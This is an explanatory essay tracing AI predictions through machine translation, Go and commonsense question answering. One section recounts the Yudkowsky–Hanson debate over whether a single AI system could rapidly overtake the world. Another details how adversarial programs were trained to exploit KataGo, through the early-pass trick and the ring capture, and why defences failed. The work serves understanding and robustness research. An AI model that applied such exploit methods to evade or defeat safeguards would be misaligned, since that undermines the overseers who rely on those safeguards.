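The group sent its first results to COLING, a leading conference on computational linguistics. Jelinek later published part of an anonymous review dated March 1988. The reviewer wrote that everyone had recognised the statistical approach as a mistake by 1950, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." Jelinek calls this a rejection, but the proceedings for that year list a paper by the group, *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988), so the organisers seem to have accepted the work despite the review. The reviewer's view was common, however. Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, recalls that most experts in AI and language processing agreed with Chomsky that the probability of a sentence was a useless notion.

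Wilks (1993), who had spent years building programs that represented meaning with symbols, conceded in *Developments in MT Research in the US* that IBM's method had done better than many sceptics thought possible. But in tests supervised by DARPA, IBM's system, Candide, did significantly worse than SYSTRAN, an old commercial program with hand-written dictionaries and rules. The quality of Candide's translations also varied more from text to text.

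According to Wilks, purely statistical methods had stalled at translating about 40% of sentences acceptably. IBM had then begun adding tables of word forms, labels for word senses and other linguistic information. He compared the result to stone soup, the folk tale in which a traveller offers to make soup from a stone and gets all the flavour from ingredients that the villagers add.

Wilks agreed with Bar-Hillel and gave his own example: "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall." To translate this into a language that marks gender, the translator has to know that the women fell. Wilks could not imagine a serious statistical method that would get this right. The pronoun puzzles of the Winograd Schema Challenge pose the same kind of problem, and Davis (2016) turned them back into translation tests in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*.

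Wilks did see how he might be wrong. He wrote that with enough text, any phenomenon will leave statistical traces, and that a model able to use chains of 75,000 words could easily generate whole novels. He dismissed this as impractical, since counting sequences of more than three words was already too much for the computers of the day. He also doubted that anyone could really imagine summarising texts or answering questions by statistics alone. Language models now do both, and many can take in more than 75,000 words at a time. Their neural networks learn patterns that carry over to sequences that weren't in their training data, so they don't need to count long sequences, which would still be hopeless.

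By 1996 a compromise looked likely. In an essay in Knoblock's collection *Statistical versus knowledge-based machine translation*, Eduard Hovy, who worked on knowledge-based translation, observed that after five years and four government evaluations, Candide had added linguistic knowledge and its knowledge-based rival had added statistics. He expected every serious future system to be a hybrid, and large knowledge bases to become central in the long run. Sergei Nirenburg thought translation was too complex for the statistical methods of the time. But he noted that the best chess programs, which used little knowledge of strategy, consistently beat programs built on AI principles. If statistics succeeded in translation, he wrote, rule-based systems might likewise lose to statistical ones.

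Eugene Charniak, who received his field's lifetime achievement award in 2011, said that he and many others had taken a "false track" in believing that the mathematics behind language processing was logic, according to Brown University's *Charniak gets lifetime award* (2011).

### Neural translation and the first parity claim

From about 2014, neural networks replaced the tables of word correspondences. A neural translator represents each word as a list of numbers learned during training. One part of the network processes the source sentence, and another generates the translation one word at a time. At each step, a mechanism called attention weights each source word by its relevance to the next word of the translation. Google started moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016.

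The transformer, introduced in 2017, also applies attention between the words of a single text, so the numbers for "pen" depend on whether "toy", "box" or "ink" appears in the text, even several sentences away. Context resolves the ambiguity, as Weaver wanted it to, but only because training on millions of other sentences has determined how each word should affect the rest. The transformer's designers first tested it on translation, but they gave it no grammar or dictionary.

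In March 2018 researchers at Microsoft claimed human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual raters had scored sentences one at a time and rated the system's about as highly as professional translators'. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then gave the same translations to professional translators, who compared them either sentence by sentence or as whole articles. The translators had no significant preference on accuracy when they judged isolated sentences, but they clearly preferred the human version when they judged whole articles. A program that handles each sentence separately can translate a name one way in the first paragraph and another way in the third, and raters can't notice this inconsistency when they see only one sentence at a time.

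That objection concerned a weakness engineers could fix, and many systems now translate whole documents. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter raised a deeper one in an essay for *The Atlantic* in January 2018. He gave Google Translate a passage about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". French possessives agree in gender with the thing owned, not the owner, so the program wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture", which doesn't show whose car is whose. A person who understood the passage would have found another way to say it. Hofstadter concluded that the program processed text without understanding anything. He thought that high-level translation would require understanding and that a machine might one day achieve it, but he did not expect this soon.

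### Language models against professional translators

The best regular evidence comes from WMT, an annual conference that tests translation systems on new texts. Its organisers commission human translations, called references, and in some tests judges score these alongside the machines' output without treating them as correct. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compared the rankings from several years in which experts marked individual errors. A human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. The experts found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated passages, depending on the language pair.

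In 2025 the organisers made the test harder by choosing difficult texts and presenting them as whole documents. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, beat the other systems in 14 pairs. Transcribed speech was the hardest to translate and literary texts the easiest, but the English literary text was an amateur story from a fan fiction site and so a poor test of literary skill.

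The human translations are an imperfect benchmark too. Tom Kocmi, first author of the WMT findings, told the trade publication Slator that the translators faced fatigue and time pressure and could not start from machine output as many professionals do. He called claims of human parity unreliable. Machines often beat the translators WMT hired under those conditions, but a careful expert with more time might still do better. Bar-Hillel's standard, however, was the average qualified translator, and machines have probably met it on general texts in several language pairs.

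Translation models have done less well on specialised texts. The organisers of WMT's terminology test (2025) describe general translation between major languages as nearly human in quality but say that science, finance and law are "far from being solved", because terms in these fields must be correct and consistent. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) reports that models translating scientific texts between English and Turkish were still well behind human experts in following expert terminology. Many of the experts of 1971 had expected technical writing to be the easy part.

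The reference translations for the 2026 tests are machine output that people have edited or that a program has selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026). *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports a language model's ranking of the entries, in which edited machine translations had the best average rank, 1.3, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The ranking may be unfair to people, since a language model may rank translations higher when they stay close to the structure of the original, as edited machine output tends to do. If the ranking is roughly right, Bar-Hillel's proposed partnership of machine and human editor still produces the best translations.

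### Bar-Hillel's challenge today

Bar-Hillel offered to take any program said to produce high-quality translations and find a sentence it would translate wrongly. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues did this on a larger scale in *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), collecting 3,456 texts, images and recordings in 109 languages that leading systems translate wrongly. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, refers to a woman. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it, although the holders of a men's record must be men.

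The example resembles the box in the pen, since the translator must supply a fact that the sentence does not state. But current language models have the necessary knowledge and do not always use it, which is probably a different difficulty from the one Bar-Hillel described. A model can identify whether men or women hold men's records. Zouhar and colleagues note that a model that misses this error when judging translations can catch it when told to check the gender.

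The collection supports the fourth step of Bar-Hillel's argument, that hard sentences keep turning up. It does not show how often systems make such mistakes, because contributors submitted examples on which systems had failed. Bar-Hillel's own sentence would now be a poor test because it has appeared in books and articles for more than sixty years, usually with the answer, so a model could get it right from memory.

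### Which step of the argument failed

Weaver was right that surrounding words can settle the meaning of "pen," but only for a reader or machine that has knowledge the passage doesn't contain, as Bar-Hillel pointed out.

Bar-Hillel's argument failed in claiming that nobody could supply the knowledge. When he dismissed the idea of a universal encyclopedia, he imagined people providing it, and he was right that this would be an enormous job. He did not consider that a machine might learn most of what it needed from ordinary text. Few people write that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens, but many write about putting toys in boxes and pens in pockets, and a model can predict such sentences better if it captures roughly how big these things are.

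His point about the chairs shows that no list of facts could be complete. This is a good objection to an encyclopedia but a weaker one to a neural network, which can give answers that nobody stored in it. Researchers disagree about how far networks infer these answers as people do, but translation requires only correct answers.

His remark about learning machines has held up better than his famous example, because no program without the ability to learn has ever met his standard. Neural translation would refute the appendix if it stood alone, but the full survey left open the possibility that a machine that learns could succeed, which is arguably what happened.

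### Sorting the reactions

Before machine translation succeeded, a few people had suggested that it might not need general intelligence. In 1968 the Bulgarian researcher Alexander Ljudskanov, whom Lehmann and Stachowitz quote, complained that his colleagues confused the knowledge needed to translate with the knowledge needed for a complete theory of language. Nirenburg's comparison with chess also left open the possibility that methods with no model of human thought would solve translation. The neural engines of the late 2010s gave this view some support, because they translated news well but could do nothing else.

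The more common reaction has been that machines have not really solved the task. Church said this in 1996, as did Läubli, Sennrich and Volk in response to the parity claim. Jelinek, whose group had started the statistical revival, still thought in 2009 that the field was "very far from solving the problems". The objection still holds for reliability, though no longer for average quality on general texts. Critics moved from isolated sentences to whole documents and then to sentences chosen because machines fail on them, which might look like the AI effect, but the sentence about the nurses is ordinary English that a competent Czech translator would handle without trouble.

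The evidence for the third reply, that the successful systems have some generality, comes from after 2022. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) found that dedicated engines such as Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below general language models on every task. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin et al., 2026) describes how an Amsterdam team covered all 23 language directions by having language models write and revise several versions of each passage and then vote on the best. The same kinds of model also answer questions and write programs. General models overtook specialised ones, which is what one would expect if Bar-Hillel and Hofstadter were right that good translation draws on general knowledge.

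However, the general models also had much more text and computing power, and a translation-only system with the same resources might have been equally good. Specialised training can still give better results on narrow tasks. In the Turkish test that FAU describes, a small model trained for this task beat GPT-5.2 at editing translations to fit a glossary. A fair comparison would train a translation-only system with as much data and computation as a leading language model, but without text from which it could learn much else. That may be impossible, because people translate text about every subject.

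Hofstadter had less reason than other experts to dismiss the success of machine translation as a narrow trick, because he had said beforehand that translation at the highest level requires understanding. In 2023 he said publicly that AI's progress had shaken his beliefs about the mind.

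## Go

A machine had to know how big toy boxes are to translate Bar-Hillel's sentence, but a Go player needs no knowledge of the world because everything that matters is on the board. Some people still thought Go required something like a human mind, because strong players rely on judgement that they cannot put into words.

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent can't legally fill one eye while the other is open.

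### Why Go seemed to need judgement

Chess programs of the 1990s looked ahead through possible moves and replies and scored the resulting positions, but neither step worked in Go. A chess player has about 35 legal moves on an average turn and a Go player about 200, according to The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997). Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 1.5 million possibilities in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. IBM's Deep Blue, which had just beaten the world chess champion, examined some 200 million positions a second. At that speed, a Go program looking 14 moves ahead would have needed a year and a half for each move, even if it skipped unpromising lines.

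Judging who was ahead was the harder problem. A chess program can roughly estimate this by adding up the pieces, counting a pawn as 1, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. In Go all stones are alike, and a single move can turn a player's large territory into a captured group. Experts sense by looking at a group whether it is "alive" or "dead".

The statistician I. J. Good had described this difficulty decades earlier in *The Mystery of Go* (1965). He observed that experienced players often can't explain convincingly to a beginner why one move is better than another. They call a move influential, too bold or too timid, but nobody had made much progress in turning such remarks into numbers. Good expected Go to be harder to program than chess, and suggested either formalising the principles of good strategy or designing a program that learns.

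Programmers spent most of the next thirty years trying to write the principles of Go into their programs. David Fotland's The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs of 1997, recognised about 1,100 patterns of stones and had some 200 strategic ideas, such as "attack a weak group". It used them to narrow the 200 possible moves to five or ten. Fotland told The New York Times that a programmer had to "make a program play smart like a person". The programs still played poorly. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, said a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program within a few months of learning the game.

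### What people predicted

Hut thought a computer might need a hundred years to beat the best humans, "maybe even longer", but it took 19. HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play* recounts its writer's predictions of 1997 for chess, which was correct, and about 2035 for Go. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, came much closer in 2007 by guessing about ten years. But he expected chess-style search to win and saw no significant role for a newer method based on random sampling, which the winning program used.

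Rémi Coulom, who had invented that method, was too cautious about the date. His program, Crazy Stone, played in a 2014 tournament in Tokyo that Alan Levinovitz covered for *Wired*, in an article noted by the American Go E-Journal (2014). It went on to beat a professional who had given it a four-stone head start. Asked when a machine would win without a head start, Coulom said "maybe ten years" and added that he didn't like to make predictions, but it took only two years.

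These people also disagreed about what a win would mean. The Times article said it would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming "as good as the real thing". Hsu recalled that after Deep Blue's victory, critics complained that his team had tailored its methods to chess and pointed to Go as a better test. Many Go players considered their game the last bastion of human superiority over computers.

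The programmers mostly thought Go was merely a hard problem. Coulom called it "spectacularly challenging" but said it had "nothing to do with making a human intelligence". He said this before a program had mastered the game, so he was not changing his standard in response to the result. DeepMind, the Google-owned company that built the winning program, took a position in between. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) presented games as a testing ground for flexible algorithms that might tackle problems in ways similar to humans.

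### Monte Carlo tree search

Coulom's method, which he introduced in 2006, avoids the scoring problem. It is hard to tell who is ahead in the middle of a game of Go, but easy to tell who has won a finished one. Monte Carlo tree search therefore plays games to the end and counts the wins. It repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves through the tree of positions examined so far.
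2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Play the rest of the game with random moves.
4. Record the winner at every position along the path.

The program then plays the move it has tried most often. Random players are terrible, but a position from which Black wins 60% of random games is usually better for Black than one from which Black wins 45%. The method needs no theory of influence or territory.

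It made programs much stronger, but before AlphaGo, top professionals could still give the best programs a three-stone head start and win, according to a short history from the University of Alberta.

### AlphaGo

DeepMind kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The *policy network* gives each legal move in a position a probability. It first learned to predict the moves of human experts, using 30 million examples (World Economic Forum, *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go*, 2017), and then improved by playing against itself. The *value network* estimates the chance of winning from a position, which serves the same purpose as adding up pieces in chess. It learned from the results of games that AlphaGo had played against itself.

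At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

average result + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

The average result comes from the search so far. P is the policy network's probability for the move, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often it has tried all the moves together, and c is a constant that controls how adventurous the search is. Suppose the search has made 100 tries from some position and c is 1 (the numbers are invented):

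| Move | P | Tries | Average result | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.20 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

A has done slightly better so far, but the search tries B next because it has explored B much less. If further search of B gives poor results, B's average falls, its bonus shrinks and the search returns to A. The search largely ignores C because the policy network predicts that experts would hardly ever play it. So the policy network reduces the number of moves the search must consider, and the value network reduces how far ahead it must look.

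AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, Lee Sedol of South Korea 4–1 in March 2016 and the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's move 37 astonished the commentators. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but after this move he called the program creative. One of the engineers called it "a very, very simple program". Dean, who teaches the subject at Cornell, largely agrees, noting that AlphaGo consisted of fairly standard pieces.

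Lee and the engineer may both have been right. The policy network had learned from human games and assigned the move a very low probability. The search could still find it by examining the positions that followed, even though neither the network nor the search contained a theory of creativity.

### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without the human games it had used for earlier versions. AlphaGo Zero has a single network, which starts with random weights and outputs both move probabilities and the chance of winning. When the search reaches a new position, it uses the network's estimate of the chance of winning instead of playing the game out with random moves.

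The program learns by playing against itself. Before every move it runs the tree search, which usually chooses better than the network alone because it looks ahead. If the network gave move B a probability of 0.2 but 70% of the search's tries began with B, training pushes the 0.2 towards 0.7. Training also pushes the predicted chance of winning towards the actual result of the game. The improved network then guides a better search, which provides better moves to learn from.

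The first games are nonsense, but the rules still determine a winner, which is enough for learning to start. After three days and about five million games, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had defeated Lee. Quanta Magazine (2018) reported that AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games between them. A successor called AlphaZero was given the rules of chess and the Japanese game shogi, and soon beat the best specialised programs for both.

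Good was right to suggest a learning program in 1965. AlphaGo Zero started with none of the patterns and proverbs that Fotland had typed into his program, although it rediscovered many of them, so Fotland was wrong that a program had to play like a person.

### What the programmers built in

DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero described it as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats any mind as the product of four things: built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing information, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost none of the first three. DeepMind's programs had quite a lot:

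| Built in | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero (chess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and board layout | yes | yes | yes |
| Tree search | yes | yes | yes |
| Convolution | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetries of the board | yes | yes | no |
| Hand-designed features of positions | yes | no | no |
| Human games to learn from | yes | no | no |

Convolution is a network design that checks for the same patterns at every point on the board, so the network can recognize a shape in one corner after learning it in another. The symmetries are reflections and rotations, which leave a Go position just as good for Black as before. This is not true of chess, where pawns move in only one direction, and Marcus points out that people, not the program, knew to leave the symmetries out for chess.

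The tree search matters most to Marcus's argument. DeepMind's programmers wrote the search procedure, and no version of AlphaGo learned it. Marcus compares AlphaGo with an earlier DeepMind system for Atari video games, which had no search and no built-in rules. He assumes that the Atari system would have failed at Go, and infers that AlphaGo owed some of its strength to the extra structure. He therefore calls AlphaGo a hybrid of deep learning and old-fashioned symbolic AI, the kind of system he had been recommending. He expects other kinds of problems to need other built-in parts, such as a way to represent other people's intentions.

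DeepMind answered part of this criticism in 2020 with MuZero, which learned a model of how each game responds to a move and used it to search. MuZero mastered Go, chess, shogi and the Atari games. This showed that the full rules did not have to be built in, and that one design could handle both the board games and the video games, which Marcus had said would need different machinery. Marcus could reply that MuZero's tree search was still written by hand.

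How much this concedes depends on what kind of structure search is. Search contains no theory of Go, and DeepMind used the same procedure for chess, so it is more general than Fotland's patterns or a translator's grammar. The computer scientist Richard Sutton counts search, along with learning, among the general methods that succeed by using more computation. But search suits games with clear moves and outcomes far better than it suits tasks such as conversation.

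Search also appears to matter more for learning Go than for playing it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that, without search, KataGo's network plays about as well as one of Europe's hundred best players. This does not show that search was unnecessary, because the network had learned by imitating a search. The same limitation applies to experiments on transformers that play board games without search.

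Marcus's other complaint was that the programs were rigid. A person who has learned Go can play on a smaller board, lose on purpose or explain a move to a child, while AlphaGo Zero could do none of these without retraining. Board size turned out to be easy to fix, and a single KataGo network can play on several sizes. But more training on Go has not produced a program that can teach the game.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

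Another argument was about what a simple program's success implied about general intelligence. Since 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had been debating whether a single AI system could rapidly overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson thought this was unlikely because he expected powerful AI to depend on accumulated knowledge of many fields and on specialized parts made by many companies.

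Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of that debate. DeepMind alone had merged two networks into one, discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and produced a stronger player, without buying parts from an industry of Go specialists. In about two years, programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so far ahead that DeepMind lost interest. He agreed that AlphaGo was not generally intelligent, but argued that if progress depended on slowly collecting knowledge and components, even narrow AI should not have advanced like this. He also admitted that he had lost money betting against AlphaGo, because progress was faster than even he had expected.

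Hanson replied that computer science had always had simple, general tools with superhuman abilities, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. But people solve most practical problems by combining such tools in complicated ways, and managing the complications is most of the work. One more tool was therefore weak evidence on whether a few simple tools could do nearly every job in the economy. Hanson thought the best evidence would be how complex the strongest and broadest systems turned out to be. The human brain was arguably one such system, and AI had not yet produced any.

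Hanson was right that a Go program could not settle the question, but language models have since come much closer to the kind of system he wanted to examine. They use one general-purpose network design to translate, write programs and answer questions, which fits Yudkowsky's view of architecture better than Hanson's. A later assessment, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, also finds Yudkowsky "obviously right" to have dismissed Cyc, a hand-built collection of commonsense facts, and notes that modern systems do not need it.

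But language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero had most impressed Yudkowsky by discarding human knowledge. Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge has therefore held up better than his emphasis on specialised parts.

### How Go is easier than the world

In 2017 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy listed ways in which Go is easier than the real world. *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) gives a similar list. In Go, a move always has the same effect, and both players can see the whole board. The moves are discrete, the rules are fully known, and the position does not change while a player thinks. Games end, have a clear score, and take little computation to simulate. AlphaGo Zero's training depended on most of these features. A robot cannot practise a task five million times in three days, and nobody can score each of a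 diplomat's remarks as a win or a loss.

The essay concludes that forecasts of imminent general intelligence based only on AlphaGo "can be safely dismissed". It cites the video game Dota 2, in which teams act continuously and see only part of the map, as an example of a problem still "far beyond our grasp". OpenAI's program beat the Dota 2 world champions about a year later, in April 2019. Other programs have since mastered poker and Stratego, in which players hide information from each other. Self-play evidently did not need several of the features on the list.

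Defenders of the list can answer that these are all still games, which always produce a winner and which programs can play against themselves any number of times. Easy practice and a clear score have continued to matter. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026), an episode about rebuilding AlphaGo with modern tools, contrasts AlphaGo's training with that of language models. AlphaGo's search suggests a better choice at every move. A language model may write 100,000 fragments of text before it reaches a right answer, and simple training methods must then work out which of them helped. The episode still calls AlphaGo the cleanest example of the basic parts of intelligence, which it lists as search, learning from experience and self-play.

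The 2018 list describes Go as "single-agent", which looks like a mistake because Go has an opponent who can look for weaknesses.

### How weak players beat superhuman programs

Wang and colleagues searched for such weaknesses in KataGo. They trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from them. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. They rewarded the adversary for beating that copy, so it did not need to play Go well.

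The first adversary exploited the scoring rules that computers use. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under those rules. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way, but the trick was easy to prevent. After the researchers programmed KataGo not to pass when passing could change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A new adversary trained against this protected version found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

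More search helps KataGo, but the adversary still wins most games. It won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. At ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, who see what it is doing and save their stones.

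People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a strong player, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server without computer help. The researcher won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Others have beaten several rival Go programs in the same way.

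Beginners learn that a surrounded group is lost, whatever its shape, rings included. KataGo had apparently learned something that gave the right answer only for the shapes that come up when it plays against itself. It can be far better than any human in normal games and still lack an idea that amateurs have.

It may be unfair to hold KataGo to this standard, since nobody can play millions of games against a frozen copy of a human champion, and such an attack might reveal human blind spots too. But a champion who lost to a ring would watch for rings in the next game, whereas KataGo's network doesn't change between games, and even retraining has not fixed the weakness.

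### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developer began adding positions with rings to its training in December 2022. The retrained KataGo beat the original adversary in all 50 games of one test. After more training, however, the adversary won 47% of games against the retrained KataGo by using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They examined later versions of KataGo, which had more than twice as much of the developer's special training. They put another copy through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack and KataGo learned to defend. Finally, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images, and trained a new Go program to see whether convolution was to blame. Convolution works on small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might miss that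 a large ring is surrounded.

New adversaries beat all three:

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. One adversary, trained from an early starting point against the nine-round version, won 81% of games when its opponent searched 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Another adversary beat the December 2023 version with a trick that did not involve rings: KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules then forbid it to recapture. The defences worked well against fixed attacks but failed against an opponent who could adapt, even when the new ring differed from the old one in ways that a human would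 barely notice.

The vision transformer's failure is the most informative of these results because it shows that two quite different network designs learned the same mistake. If convolution had caused the weakness, an advocate of better-designed networks could have cited it as a case where architecture mattered. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays opponents with its own habits gains little from building or attacking large rings. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which would change the program's experience but not its architecture. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would learn the general idea.

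## Commonsense question answering

KataGo plays Go better than any human but lacks an idea that beginners learn. In everyday life, people rely on a huge number of such ideas about objects, time and each other, most of them too obvious to mention. Researchers call this knowledge, and the ability to reason with it, common sense. For decades, many researchers thought a machine could have common sense only if people wrote the knowledge down in formal logic.

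### Putting common sense into logic

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, proposed in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) that a program could reason about everyday situations by making deductions from statements in formal logic. His example was a program that works out how to get someone to the airport. The program starts with the facts that the person is at a desk, the desk and the car are at home, people can walk around at home, and cars can drive anywhere in the county, which contains the airport. It deduces that the person should walk to the car and drive to the airport. To improve the program, people would only have to add more statements.

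The largest attempt to carry out this plan was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. His team wrote everyday facts and rules in a logical language, and a separate program drew conclusions from them, so nobody had to enter the fact that a room with eight chairs has more than five. Facts of this sort had made Bar-Hillel give up on a universal encyclopedia. Lenat hoped Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. The team entered millions of statements over nearly four decades, but Cyc never reached that point.

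### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a researcher in logic and knowledge, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense meant to replace the Turing test, which programs can do well in by dodging questions. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had developed the challenge with Levesque.

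Levesque took his model from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers must use what they know about councils, protests and reasons for refusing a permit.

A pair of sentences counts as a Winograd schema if it meets six conditions:

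1. The sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. Changing the special word changes what the pronoun naturally refers to.
4. Simple facts about which words can go together don't settle the answer. This excludes a pair about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills can't be pregnant.
5. Word frequencies don't settle it either. This excludes a racecar that zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.
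6. Both sentences sound so natural that a reader might not notice the ambiguity.

The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun, or the noun that is more common in English, will give the same answer for both sentences in a pair. That answer is right for one and wrong for the other, so the program will score 50% on average. To do better, a program must use the special word. It could still do this without common sense if that word were associated with one of the nouns, which is why Levesque needed the fifth condition.

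His best-known schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", with "small" as the alternative to "large". Like Bar-Hillel's box in the pen, it depends on the sizes of things and their containers. A program like Cyc could use the general rule that if an object doesn't fit in a container, a larger object won't fit in it, and the object won't fit in a smaller container. "Too large" implies that making the thing smaller would help. A smaller trophy might fit, but a smaller suitcase still wouldn't hold the trophy, so "it" must be the trophy. The same rule would help a robot pack a van or a reader follow a story about moving house. The designers expected that a machine able to solve the schemas would know much more than they required, and could learn still more.

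They also expected schemas to be easy to write, but Davis could produce only about three an hour. The standard collection has 273 sentences.

### From chance to 90%

The designers held the challenge as a contest only once, in 2016. The software company Nuance had offered $25,000 for accuracy close to a human's. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2023) puts human accuracy at 92% to 96%. Six programs attempted a qualifying round of 60 pronoun questions, which came mostly from published writing and had no twins. The best scored 58%. If every question had two possible answers, the best of six random guessers would score at least that high slightly more than half the time. Nuance withdrew the prize in 2018.

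Most of the losing programs used hand-written knowledge, but only what they needed for the examples already published. They contained so little knowledge that their failure is weak evidence against Cyc's approach. According to Kocijan and colleagues, a more general difficulty was converting the relevant information in a sentence into a form the program could reason with. A small mistake in that conversion could make a schema unsolvable, however much knowledge the program contained.

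Language models avoid that step. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and asked which version a model found more probable. They got better results by counting only the words after the noun. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the last word (the numbers are invented):

| Text so far | "large" | "small" |
|---|---|---|
| The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too … | 0.10 | 0.02 |
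| The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too … | 0.04 | 0.20 |

If the sentence ends in "large", the program compares 0.10 with 0.04 and chooses the trophy. If it ends in "small", the program compares 0.02 with 0.20 and chooses the suitcase. Including the probability of the noun itself would distort the comparison. If the model assigned "suitcase" ten times the probability of "trophy" after "because the", the program would choose the suitcase in both cases.

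Jelinek's trigrams couldn't do this, because "fit" is too far from "large", but a transformer can.

Trinh and Le's models scored 63.8%. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 70.7% in early 2019, with no training on pronoun questions. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% with Google's BERT, a transformer that had learned to fill in missing words. They *fine-tuned* BERT, which means they continued its training on a smaller set of examples, in this case pronoun questions with their answers.

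In *WinoGrande*, published that November, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) reached 90.1%. They had paid people online to write twin sentences and had others check them, which left about 53,000 usable questions. They then looked for wording that gave away the answer. In one pair, a monkey loves balls and ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other, so a program could answer by matching the pleasant word with the thing the monkey loves.

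To find such patterns automatically, they used RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text, to turn each question into a list of numbers. They trained 64 very simple classifiers on random samples of these lists, removed the questions whose answers the classifiers could usually guess, and repeated the process until few such questions were left. About 12,000 questions passed this filter. People answered 94% of the remaining test questions correctly, and RoBERTa answered 79.1% correctly after fine-tuning on about 41,000 questions, including easier ones that the filter had removed.

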